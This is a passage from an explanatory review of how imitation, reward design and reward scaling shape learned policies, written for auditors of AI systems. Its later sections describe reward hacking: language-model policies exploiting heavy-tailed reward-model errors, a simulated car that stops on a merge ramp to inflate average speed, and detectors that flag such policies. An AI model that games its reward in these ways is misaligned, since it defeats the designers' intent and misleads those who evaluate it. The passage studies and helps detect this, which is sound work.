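where $R$ is the largest possible return and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The length of the task does not appear. If every step can earn a point, $R$ equals the number of steps and the loss grows linearly. If the task ends in a single score, it need not grow at all.

The result requires the candidate policies to include the demonstrator's own, and to share their parameters across steps, as most neural networks do. The candidates are unlikely to include a human driver's policy, and human drivers don't always act the same way in the same situation. Foster and colleagues prove that with variable demonstrators, the number of recordings needed can still grow with the square of the task's length when every step earns reward. The remaining error can also still compound if no candidate matches the demonstrator. In their experiments, copies of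 a simulated walker and an Atari player did no worse on longer tasks. Copies that had to close brackets in the right order did worse, because longer sequences call for a more complex policy. The demonstrators were neural networks with the same architecture as the copies, which guaranteed that the candidates included the demonstrator's policy.

A copy can choose exactly the same word or chess move as its demonstrator, but it can't reliably choose exactly the same steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the reassuring bounds depend on such exact matches. The paper constructs tasks in which disturbances die out by themselves, yet any smooth, deterministic copy makes larger errors when it acts than it does on the demonstrations, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The recordings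 fit two possible systems, and whatever the learner learns destabilises one of them. This is a worst case, and copies of the simulated walker, which also had continuous actions, showed no such growth.

Two common practices in robotics help limit the growth of errors. In the first, the robot carries out several predicted actions before it observes its surroundings again. In the second, the designers add noise to the demonstrator's actions, so that the recordings include recoveries from small mistakes. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that the first practice prevents errors from growing exponentially if the system settles down by itself, and that adding noise can prevent this even if the system does not. If it does not, no algorithm can avoid the problem using ordinary demonstrations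 alone. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the designers added noise during recording, which the objective does not show.

### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can predict demonstrations well for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose camera shows a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on recordings of the driver can predict them almost perfectly by braking whenever the light is on. When that policy drives the car, the light stays off until the policy itself brakes, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. Covering the dashboard improves the driving, even though it removes information.

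To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input of several standard tasks, for example as a small number in the corner of an Atari screen. The copies then needed many more demonstrations to do as well as ordinary copies, or failed completely. In Pong, the copy with the extra number predicted unseen demonstrations better than the ordinary copy but scored lower when it played.

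They found the same pattern in earlier results from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game GTA V. A policy given the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without it, so an auditor who relied on the prediction score would have approved that policy. But it drove little more than half as far as the other (144.92 against 268.95) and collided almost twice as often (6.49 against 3.38, with wide variation).

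The remedy was to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then search for the subset that contains the true causes. The search either asks an expert what to do in situations where the candidates disagree, or runs the candidates and compares their returns. The second method needs a reward, although the original policy was trained without one. It found the right inputs within tens of runs on two simulated control tasks, and it also worked on the Atari games, where asking the expert was ineffective.

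*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identifies copying the previous action as a widespread form of causal confusion. *GABRIL* (2025), which uses records of where people look to guide a policy towards the right cues, still treats causal confusion as a common problem. Learning a reward from people's choices does not avoid it either. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which rewards learned from large numbers of comparisons still relied on the wrong cues.

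### Working back from behaviour to a reward

An auditor might prefer to infer a reward function from the demonstrations and read that. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that several usually fit. A driver who always stays behind a lorry may want to save fuel or may dislike changing lanes. More recordings of the same road won't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same driving. Recordings from a different environment, such as a road where overtaking saves fuel, can help.

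The method also needs an assumption about how the demonstrator turns preferences into actions. Suppose a driver waits for a bigger gap 73 per cent of the time and otherwise edges in. Under the softmax model with a temperature of 1, waiting must be worth 1 point more than edging in. If the analyst assumes a noisier driver, with a temperature of 5, waiting must be worth 5 points more. Both rewards fit the recordings equally well. But if an engineer later adds a bonus of 2 for edging in, the best action is to edge in under the first reward and to wait under the second.

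People also depart from these models in systematic ways. They discount delays differently from the standard formula, and they often avoid risks that the models assume they are indifferent to. The paper cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which a wrong model of the demonstrator led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. Learning the model and the reward together from the same data does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that degenerate solutions are always available to a learner that favours the simplest joint explanation. For instance, someone who maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who minimises its negative.

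### Adding a simple reward to cloning

Cloning is weakest where demonstrations are rare, and a reward can cover those cases. In the main experiment of the Waymo study, Lu and colleagues trained a policy to maximise its return and the likelihood of the human recordings together, with a weight $\lambda$ on the second part. Their reward has two terms:

$$R = \min(d_{\text{car}} - 1,\ 0) + \text{clip}(-1 - d_{\text{edge}},\ -2,\ 0)$$

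Here $d_{\text{car}}$ is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance in metres to the road edge, negative while the car is on the road. The clip keeps the second term between −2 and 0. Both penalties start one metre before contact or the edge. At each step, the penalty is 1 for touching another car and 2 for being a metre off the road. The reward has no terms for traffic lights, comfort or progress along a route, so the policy has to learn these from the recordings.

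The table gives the results for policies trained on the hardest tenth of scenarios.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenarios | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Imitation trained in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Cloning plus reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

The paper's headline result is that the combined method reduced failures by over 38 per cent compared with imitation trained in simulation, a method that makes whole runs resemble human ones. Compared with plain cloning, the reduction was 55 per cent. The advantage is confined to difficult scenarios. Over all scenarios, imitation trained in simulation failed slightly less often than the combined method, though the difference is about the size of the variation between training runs.

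The combined policy also covers less of its route, as one might expect from a reward that only penalises danger. A small reward for progress recovered much of the distance with little loss of safety, while a large one made the driving worse. The designers also had to balance collisions against road departures, and the reward against imitation. So they still have to choose weights, and an auditor has to examine both a reward and a dataset.

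Lu and colleagues categorised 40 failures of the combined policy and 40 of the imitation policy trained in simulation. The combined policy left the road in 2 of its failures, compared with 8 for the imitation policy, but another vehicle ran into it in 15, compared with 6 for the imitation policy. The other vehicles were replaying recordings and could not react, so the simulation cannot show how many of the recorded drivers would have braked.

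Robotics has largely followed the same order, starting with imitation and adding a reward afterwards. *RL Token* (2026) calls cloning the dominant way to train general-purpose manipulation robots, and presents reinforcement learning as a way to outperform the demonstrators. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a robot's average success on four real tasks rose from 43.4 per cent after imitation to 75.1 per cent after reinforcement learning. The gain ranged from 5 percentage points on the easiest task to 50 on another. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) reports a larger increase, from about 20 per cent to nearly 100, but notes that most such work was still limited to simulation or simplified settings.

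Better demonstrations can also improve behaviour without a new reward. The driving model in *Improving While Deployed* (2026) succeeded in 70.87 per cent of difficult scenarios. Training it to copy what people did when they took over raised this to 75.30 per cent, and training it on refined versions of those imperfect takeovers raised it to 81.60 per cent. An alternative that optimised predefined objectives did slightly better with oncoming traffic but improved little elsewhere.

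Imitation alone still works poorly with very small datasets. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) includes an imitation baseline trained on 10 minutes of driving, which left the road in 55.8 per cent of scenarios when it controlled every car. Additional supervised training in simulation generally took such baselines further along their routes, but they also had more collisions and road departures. This resembles Waymo's trade-off between progress and safety, although neither version used a reward.

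### A reward held close to a cloned policy

When developers train a language model with a KL penalty for moving away from a cloned policy, the best policy has an exact formula, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

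The formula takes the probability of each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ under the reference policy $\pi_0$, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x, y)/\beta)$, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Here $r(x, y)$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a bad answer has a reference probability of 1 per cent, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 2 points above all the alternatives. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of that answer rise from 1:99 by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, so its probability becomes about 7 per cent. If an engineer triples the reward and leaves $\beta$ alone, the advantage becomes 6, the factor becomes about 403, and the probability rises to about 80 per cent. Tripling the reward doesn't change the ranking of the answers by reward, and tripling $\beta$ as well would have left the probability at about 7 per cent.

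The demonstrations matter as much as the reward here. If the developers had filtered them so that the reference policy gave the bad answer only 1 time in 10,000, the tripled reward would raise that rate to about 4 per cent. An auditor therefore needs the reference probability, the difference in reward and $\beta$. Even then, the formula describes the end point of ideal training, which a real run may not reach.

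In this example, the KL distance seems to give a useful warning, rising from about 0.08 at the original scale to 3.2 after tripling. But a policy can also collect a very large reward at a tiny KL distance. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can happen when the reward is the sum of an answer's true quality and a heavy-tailed error, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential.

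Suppose the probability that an answer's reward exceeds $t$ is $1/t^2$. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a million answers. A policy that produces them 1 per cent of the time gains at least 10 points of average reward, at a KL distance of about 0.08. Rewards above a million occur once in $10^{12}$ answers, but a policy needs to produce them only once in 100,000 answers to gain the same 10 points, and the KL distance falls to about 0.00015. As the threshold rises, the KL distance needed for the same gain shrinks towards zero. If the extreme rewards are all errors, nearly all the policy's answers are as good as before, and the higher average reward doesn't reflect any improvement.

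When the errors in the reward are light-tailed, a small KL distance limits how far the average reward can rise. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit.

They also checked two open reward models, mostly by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, and the scores looked broadly light-tailed. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found nothing that would make the attack worthwhile. A policy that used the best text from the search 1 per cent of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward while moving 13.35 units of KL distance. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Light tails also may not be enough, because the reward model's errors probably do depend on the quality of the text. Kwa and colleagues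 suggest that this dependence is why heavy optimisation of a reward model made answers worse in earlier experiments. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why the method has worked so far.

Zhang, Li and colleagues replace the KL distance with the Rényi divergence, which penalises a policy much more for making a few rare answers vastly more likely. They prove that a fixed limit on this divergence also limits the gain in reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. To test it, they trained a small language model after raising the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. This preserves the order of the answers but stretches the extremes, so that scores of 1 and 2 become 1 and 256 at the 8th power. They then scored the results with a stronger reward model used only for evaluation. These scores rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty,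 but typically rose and levelled off under the Rényi penalty. They present this as a stress test, since ordinary reward models appear light-tailed.

Other approaches change the reward or the training method. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers, and finds that this makes the KL penalty unnecessary, although training with an ordinary reward model still requires it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with gradient regularization, which did better in most of its comparisons. With neither, the policy over-optimised a reward for formatting and its accuracy fell.

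A simpler option is to bound the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses as its reward the estimated probability that an answer would beat a reference answer, which always lies between 0 and 1, and attributes its stable training to this bound. The bound rules out heavy tails but doesn't settle the reward's scale relative to $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the bad answer from the worked example could rise from 1 per cent to at most 2.7 per cent, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it could still reach 99.6 per cent. Bounding can also distort the objective when extreme outcomes can really occur. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would have no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the bound.

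## Experiments that change the size of a reward

Scaling a whole reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but it can affect whether a training algorithm learns anything, because the algorithm computes its updates from the reward. Researchers have tested this by changing the size of the reward while keeping the task fixed.

### Clipped rewards in Atari games

DQN, a system DeepMind published in 2015, learned to play many Atari video games using the same training settings. Point values vary enormously between games, so DeepMind clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. This changes nothing in Pong, where every reward is already in that range. In Ms. Pac-Man, a single ghost can be worth 1,600 points, but after clipping it is worth 1, the same as a pellet. The agent therefore learns to maximise how often it scores, regardless of how many points it gets each time. Unlike scaling, clipping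 changes the ratios between rewards, and so changes the objective.

In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) removed the clipping. They first measured the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update to the network. Its typical size varied between games by more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards, and by almost four with clipped rewards. No single step size suits such a range, because updates large enough for one game are far too large for another.

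The range is so wide partly because updates to the network's earlier layers grow faster than the rewards do. If all the rewards double, the network's prediction errors double, and so do the weights in its last layer, which have to produce larger predictions. The update to the earlier layers multiplies the errors by these weights, so it quadruples.

PopArt, their replacement for clipping, keeps running estimates of the average and spread of the values the network has to predict, and trains the network in units standardised by those estimates. Whenever the estimates change, PopArt adjusts the last layer so that the predictions stay the same when converted back to points. If the average stays at zero and the spread grows from 10 to 100, a prediction of 30 points changes from 3 units to 0.3, so PopArt divides the last layer's weights by ten. With PopArt, gradient sizes varied by less than two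 orders of magnitude.

PopArt did at least as well as clipping in 32 of 57 games, with a median difference of only 0.4 per cent in its favour, but the agents played differently. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent did not favour ghosts over pellets, while the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the PopArt agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership, shot at anything that moved, and scored more in the long run.

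Surprisingly, the agent trained on the true points scored fewer of them than the agent trained on clipped rewards. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the discount factor of 0.99, which limited both agents to rewards within the next dozen or so seconds. In this game, the distortion from clipping seems to have made up for the short horizon. An auditor who looked at the clipping or the discount factor alone would have missed this interaction.

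Clipping also relies on how the games are designed. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that collecting many rewards regardless of their size happens to suit many Atari games. The same approach might not suit motorway driving.

*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained one agent on all 57 games at once. Its median score was 110 per cent of human performance with clipped rewards and 101 per cent with raw ones. A baseline without PopArt barely reached 60 per cent with clipped rewards and stayed close to zero with raw ones. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Atari agents later moved from PopArt to a method that compresses large predicted values more than small ones.

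### Multiplying every reward by a constant

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of multiplying every reward by a constant. The experiments used DDPG, an algorithm for continuous movements in which one network estimates the value of each action and a second learns to choose actions with high estimates. DDPG was trained on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and the less stable Hopper, with five runs per setting, each using a different random seed.

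On HalfCheetah, DDPG failed to learn when the reward multiplier was below 0.01. Multipliers of 1 or 10 often worked well, although earlier papers had often reported using 0.1. The results were inconsistent across the two robots and across multipliers. They also changed when Henderson and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. The researchers inferred from this that the sensitivity to reward size comes from deep networks and gradient-based training.

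They suggest saturation as one reason large scales cause trouble. The policy network in these runs ends in a tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range −1 to 1. When the input to tanh is near zero, a small change in it changes the output by almost as much, but at an input of 3 the output changes by only about 1 per cent as much. If large rewards push the input far from zero, the network receives almost no gradient and stops improving.

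The failure at small scales, which saturation doesn't explain, may have happened because the value network had a fixed penalty on large weights. Henderson and colleagues did not test this. Multiplying the rewards by 0.01 reduces the squared prediction errors by a factor of 10,000 but doesn't change the penalty, so training may mostly shrink the weights.

The evidence from these runs is mixed. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) found that rescaling rewards did not improve DDPG on the same two robots. Henderson and colleagues also ran another algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and got average learning curves that differed significantly. With only five runs per multiplier, a moderate gap between the results for two multipliers could therefore be due to chance, though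 a complete failure to learn is harder to explain that way.

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) reports a clearer result on a small game called Catch. Luo divides each score by the reward multiplier to make the scores comparable. A standard algorithm, A2C, played almost perfectly with a multiplier of 1 but scored close to zero at both 0.001 and 1,000. PopArt raised the score at 1,000 from 0.002 to 0.996 but did not help at 0.001. Disco103, a machine-discovered update rule, scored at least 0.8 across the whole range. When Luo repeatedly erased the rule's internal memory of earlier updates, it reached 0.8 only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000. The reward function expressed the same preferences throughout, so nobody could have predicted these failures from the reward function alone.

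### Reward size against a bonus for randomness

Soft actor-critic, another widely used algorithm, is sensitive to reward scale for a different reason. Its objective includes a bonus for randomness (entropy), so larger rewards make the policy less random, as in the earlier softmax example.

*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) varied the reward scale on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. With small rewards, the policy became nearly uniform and failed to make use of the reward. With large rewards, it learned quickly at first but soon became almost deterministic, stopped exploring and settled on poor behaviour. The best scale differed between environments, and the paper describes reward scale as the only setting that needed tuning.

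*SACn* (2025) explains that the original algorithm used a fixed weight on the entropy bonus, while a later version adjusts the weight automatically to keep the entropy above a chosen minimum. If an engineer multiplies the reward by ten under the later version, the entropy weight can rise to compensate. The same edit could therefore change behaviour a lot or very little, depending on which version the team runs.

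### How group normalisation resizes a reward

Many developers of language models now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which rescales rewards automatically. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the reward function scores every answer. GRPO then subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread:

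$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers, and $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantages further from zero produce larger changes.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a length bonus adds up to 0.03. The model writes four answers, all of them correct, with bonuses of 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The average score is 1.015 and the standard deviation is about 0.011. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The whole training signal therefore comes from a term that makes up at most 3 per cent of the reward. (Some software computes the standard deviation with $G-1$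 in place of $G$, which gives advantages of about ±1.16 and ±0.39.) According to the formula, making the bonus ten times smaller would not change the advantages, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

The same bonus hardly matters when some answers are wrong:

| Group | Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages | Effect of 0.01 more bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct | 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 | 0.011 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 0.89 |
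| Two correct, two wrong | 1.00, 1.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.490 | 0.99, 1.01, −1.01, −0.99 | 0.02 |

The last column compares two answers in the same group whose bonuses differ by 0.01. That difference counts about 44 times as much in the first group as in the second. A term's effective weight is its actual influence on the updates, and its written weight is the number in the code. Under GRPO, the effective weight equals the written weight divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so it varies from group to group even when the written weight stays the same.

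The length bonus also determines a growing share of the updates as the model improves, although nobody has edited the reward. If the model answers a question correctly half the time, all four answers in a group will be correct about 6 per cent of the time. At a success rate of 90 per cent, that rises to 66 per cent. Without the bonus, those groups would have four identical scores and contribute nothing, so the bonus alone determines their updates.

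Normalisation also changes how much each question counts when the reward only marks answers right or wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the weight that GRPO gives to a small improvement on a question with success rate $p$. For large groups, this weight is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which equals 2 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 10 when $p$ is 0.99. Very easy and very hard questions therefore count more than those the model gets right half the time.

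This effect is modest in the small groups that developers use. With eight answers marked right or wrong, GRPO multiplies the differences between scores by 2 to about 3. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured average multipliers of 2.84 for its hardest questions and 2.43 for easy ones. The number of usable updates differed more, because groups with identical scores produce no update. The hardest questions contributed to an average of 2.14 training steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy ones. But in the worked example the multiplier is about 89, because a small bonus can produce a much narrower spread of scores than right-or-wrong marks can.

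### Repairs and their side effects

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, criticised both this division by the standard deviation and GRPO's division of each answer's update by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 receives a penalty of 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 if it has 1,000. The model can therefore reduce the penalty per token by writing longer wrong answers. Among correct answers, dividing by length favours short ones.

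Their fix, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. They compared it with GRPO on a small model trained on mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after reward improvement slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter, while maintaining reasoning performance. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

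Researchers had often taken it as a sign that models were learning to reason when answers grew longer during such training. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the division by length may explain part of the growth. They also found this division in all five popular open-source implementations of PPO they checked, although PPO's published formula does not include it. An auditor would find nothing about length in the reward, and reading PPO's published formula would not reveal the division either.

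Removing the division by the standard deviation restores the intended proportions in the worked example. The advantages of the four correct answers then range from −0.015 to 0.015, compared with about ±0.5 in the mixed group. But *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that, with or without the division, discarding groups with identical scores still gives too little credit to correct answers to hard questions.

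With several rewards, dropping the division can also stop a model from learning one of the rewarded behaviours. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to call software tools, using a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. After ordinary GRPO, 76 per cent of the model's outputs had the correct format. Without the division, none did in any of five runs, although average accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

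GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group, multiplies the results by their weights, adds them, and normalises the total across the training batch. Liu, Dong and colleagues designed it to address a different fault in GRPO, which can give different results the same advantage. In a group of two answers scored on two tests, if one answer fails both, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it passes one test or both. GDPO gives it twice as much for passing both. In the tool task, GDPO raised correct formatting to 81 per cent and average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 per cent. Other developers have used it, for example, to train *APE* (2026), which rewrites prompts for image generation, and the search agent in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026).

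GDPO alone does not solve the problem in the worked example, because the designer can write the length bonus in two ways that give the same total reward but different results under GDPO. If the bonus is a number between 0 and 0.03, normalising it separately removes the 0.03, and length counts about as much as correctness even in the mixed group. If the bonus is a number between 0 and 1 with a weight of 0.03, GDPO applies the weight after normalising, and the bonus usually stays small.

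Even when a weight is in the right place, changing it may have little effect on behaviour. In a test on mathematics problems, Liu, Dong and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of overlong answers on a hard competition benchmark changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25. They attribute this to staying short being much easier than solving the problems. In a similar run with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 of 500 training steps. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, changes in its weight had steadier effects.

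### Scale as a rival explanation

A replacement reward usually differs in scale from the original, so a comparison of the two needs a control for scale. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) included such a control in a study of a simulated robot arm that has to open a cabinet. Training on the final task reward throughout gave a peak success score of 0.215. Starting with a reward for partial progress and then switching to the final task reward gave 0.389.

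To test whether the improvement came from the size of the early reward rather than its content, Wu and colleagues trained on the task reward alone, rescaled to match the early one. This gave 0.235. Continually normalising the task reward did worse, at 0.078. They conclude that scale matters but does not explain the whole gain.

The results support this only weakly. Most methods had eight runs, and the normalised version had five. Scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.69 when training used only the task reward and from 0.03 to 0.66 with the switch. A paired test of the difference between those two methods gave a p-value of 0.305, so chance could easily produce a gap that large. The control is still a sound idea, and few of the other reward function comparisons discussed so far include one.

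### Written weights and effective weights

An audit that records only the weights in a reward function can get them right and still misdescribe what the system learned from. Olaleye and colleagues showed that correlated rewards shift the effective weights, and normalisation shifts them again for every question. An entropy bonus or a KL penalty changes the effect of the reward's overall scale. To know how much a length bonus mattered, an auditor needs the algorithm's code and a record of how widely each term varied within groups throughout training. A single snapshot isn't enough because, in the worked example, correctness has the most influence at first, but length may have the most by the end.

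These experiments can show that changing the size of a reward caused a change in behaviour, which is hard to establish by observing a finished system. But the outcomes were game scores, simulated movement and benchmark results, and the language models were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters in the main comparisons. None of the experiments tracked a system after release. The GDPO tests count answers over 4,000 tokens but do not measure whether anyone found the shorter answers more useful. Users might also respond to shorter answers by asking different questions. If developers then trained the model on those questions, its success rates would change, and so would the effective weights.

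## Experiments that add terms or redefine features

Unlike multiplying a reward by a constant, adding a term or changing what a term measures alters what the reward is based on. To test such changes systematically, Pan and colleagues built nine altered rewards in four simulations, trained policies on each, and scored the policies on what they considered the true reward.

### Nine altered rewards in four simulations

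In the simulations, a policy drives cars among simulated human drivers, sets social-distancing rules during an epidemic, doses insulin for a patient with diabetes, or flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues sorted their alterations to the reward function into three kinds. Misweighting keeps the right terms but gives one of them the wrong weight. A wrong concept, or "ontological misspecification", uses a different measure for the same idea. A wrong scope covers too small an area, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

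| Setting | Alteration | Kind | Low true reward? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed monitored only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Health cost penalised too little | Weight | No | No |
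| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Atari | Smooth movement given too little weight | Weight | No | No |
| Atari | Penalty for shooting included | Concept | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Concept | Yes | No |

One of the four misweightings, three of the four wrong concepts and the only wrong scope led to low true reward. In four of these five cases, behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size. In the epidemic case, for example, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low, but it meant strict rules when the public could see little sign of infection. The altered reward did not include the political damage this would cause.

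Nine cases are too few to estimate failure rates, and Pan and colleagues constructed them, so the counts partly reflect what they thought to try. The difference between weights and concepts could easily be due to chance. If four of eight alterations fail and the kind of alteration makes no difference, the failures will split between the two kinds at least as unevenly as one to three about half the time.

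A "no" in the table doesn't prove that a reward function is harmless either. The researchers mainly varied network size, but they also trained one Atari agent for longer on a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The agent's true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell, although the table lists this misweighting as harmless. In one traffic test, giving the agent finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. An audit result therefore applies to a particular reward function, amount of training and set of controls.

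In the glucose case, a reward function that is a good proxy for one patient's objective could be a bad one for another's. Pan and colleagues took the true objective to be that of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. They counted $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units. Larger networks reduced the health risk but used so much insulin that the total cost rose. *Correlated Proxies* uses the same kind of simulation, but with health as the true reward and a proxy that favours saving money on insulin. Policies trained on that proxy did about eight times worse on the health measure than the starting policy.

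### The car that stops on the ramp

In the merging case, larger networks stopped the car on the ramp because that raised the average speed. Suppose 19 cars are on a 1,500-metre stretch of motorway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, the 19 slow to 27 metres per second and the merging car averages 20, for an overall average of 26.65. If it stops, the others drive at 30 and the overall average rises to 28.5. Journeys on the motorway get about six seconds shorter, but if the stopped car waits for an hour, the average journey time for all 20 cars rises to nearly four minutes.

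Checking whether a proxy correlates with the true reward can fail to reveal that the proxy is bad. *Correlated Proxies* found a clear positive correlation between the two in simulated human-like driving. This is expected, because faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. If traffic moves at 20, 25 or 30 metres per second on different days, the same stretch takes 75, 60 or 50 seconds, and the correlation between speed and short journeys is 0.99. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the data contain almost no examples of the one situation in which high average speed doesn't mean short journeys. Training on average speed produced a policy that does stop on the ramp, and its true reward was about 25 times worse than that of human-like driving.

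Pan and colleagues took their data from the policies in training and got a different result, so the check depends on whose driving supplies the data. They compared the proxy and true rewards over 30 runs, early in training and when the proxy score peaked. The merging case was the only one with a negative correlation, so this check would have flagged it. Most of the other pairs had a positive correlation, and some of those proxies led to reward hacking anyway.

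*Correlated Proxies* includes a theorem that shows how much reassurance a correlation can give:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each $\Delta$ is the new policy's gain in reward over a base policy, such as human-like driving, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. The correlation is $r$, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the situations and actions under the new policy differ from those under the base policy. With a correlation of 0.9 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the formula guarantees an improvement only if $\chi^2$ is below about 5.3. A policy that spends 1 per cent of its time in situations that human drivers meet once in a million steps has a $\chi^2$ of about 100. If human drivers never meet those situations,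 the formula gives no guarantee of improvement.

The practical remedy is to penalise this distance during training. In the traffic simulation, the best of several penalty weights, judged by the true reward, cut total journey time to about half that of human-like driving. Designers who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the weight some other way.

### Detecting a bad policy without the true reward

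Pan and colleagues also tried to detect reward hacking by comparing a policy with a trusted one that people had found acceptable. At regular intervals in a run, a detector measures how differently the two policies would act in the same situation. Its warning score is either the average or the range of these differences.

The researchers tested the detectors on 74 policies. One researcher had labelled 38 of these policies problematic based on their true reward. The figures below give the probability that a random problematic policy gets a higher warning score than a random acceptable one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. Both columns use the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

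| Altered reward | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weight | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, wrong scope | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, average speed for journey time | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weight | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 59.5% | 88.1% |

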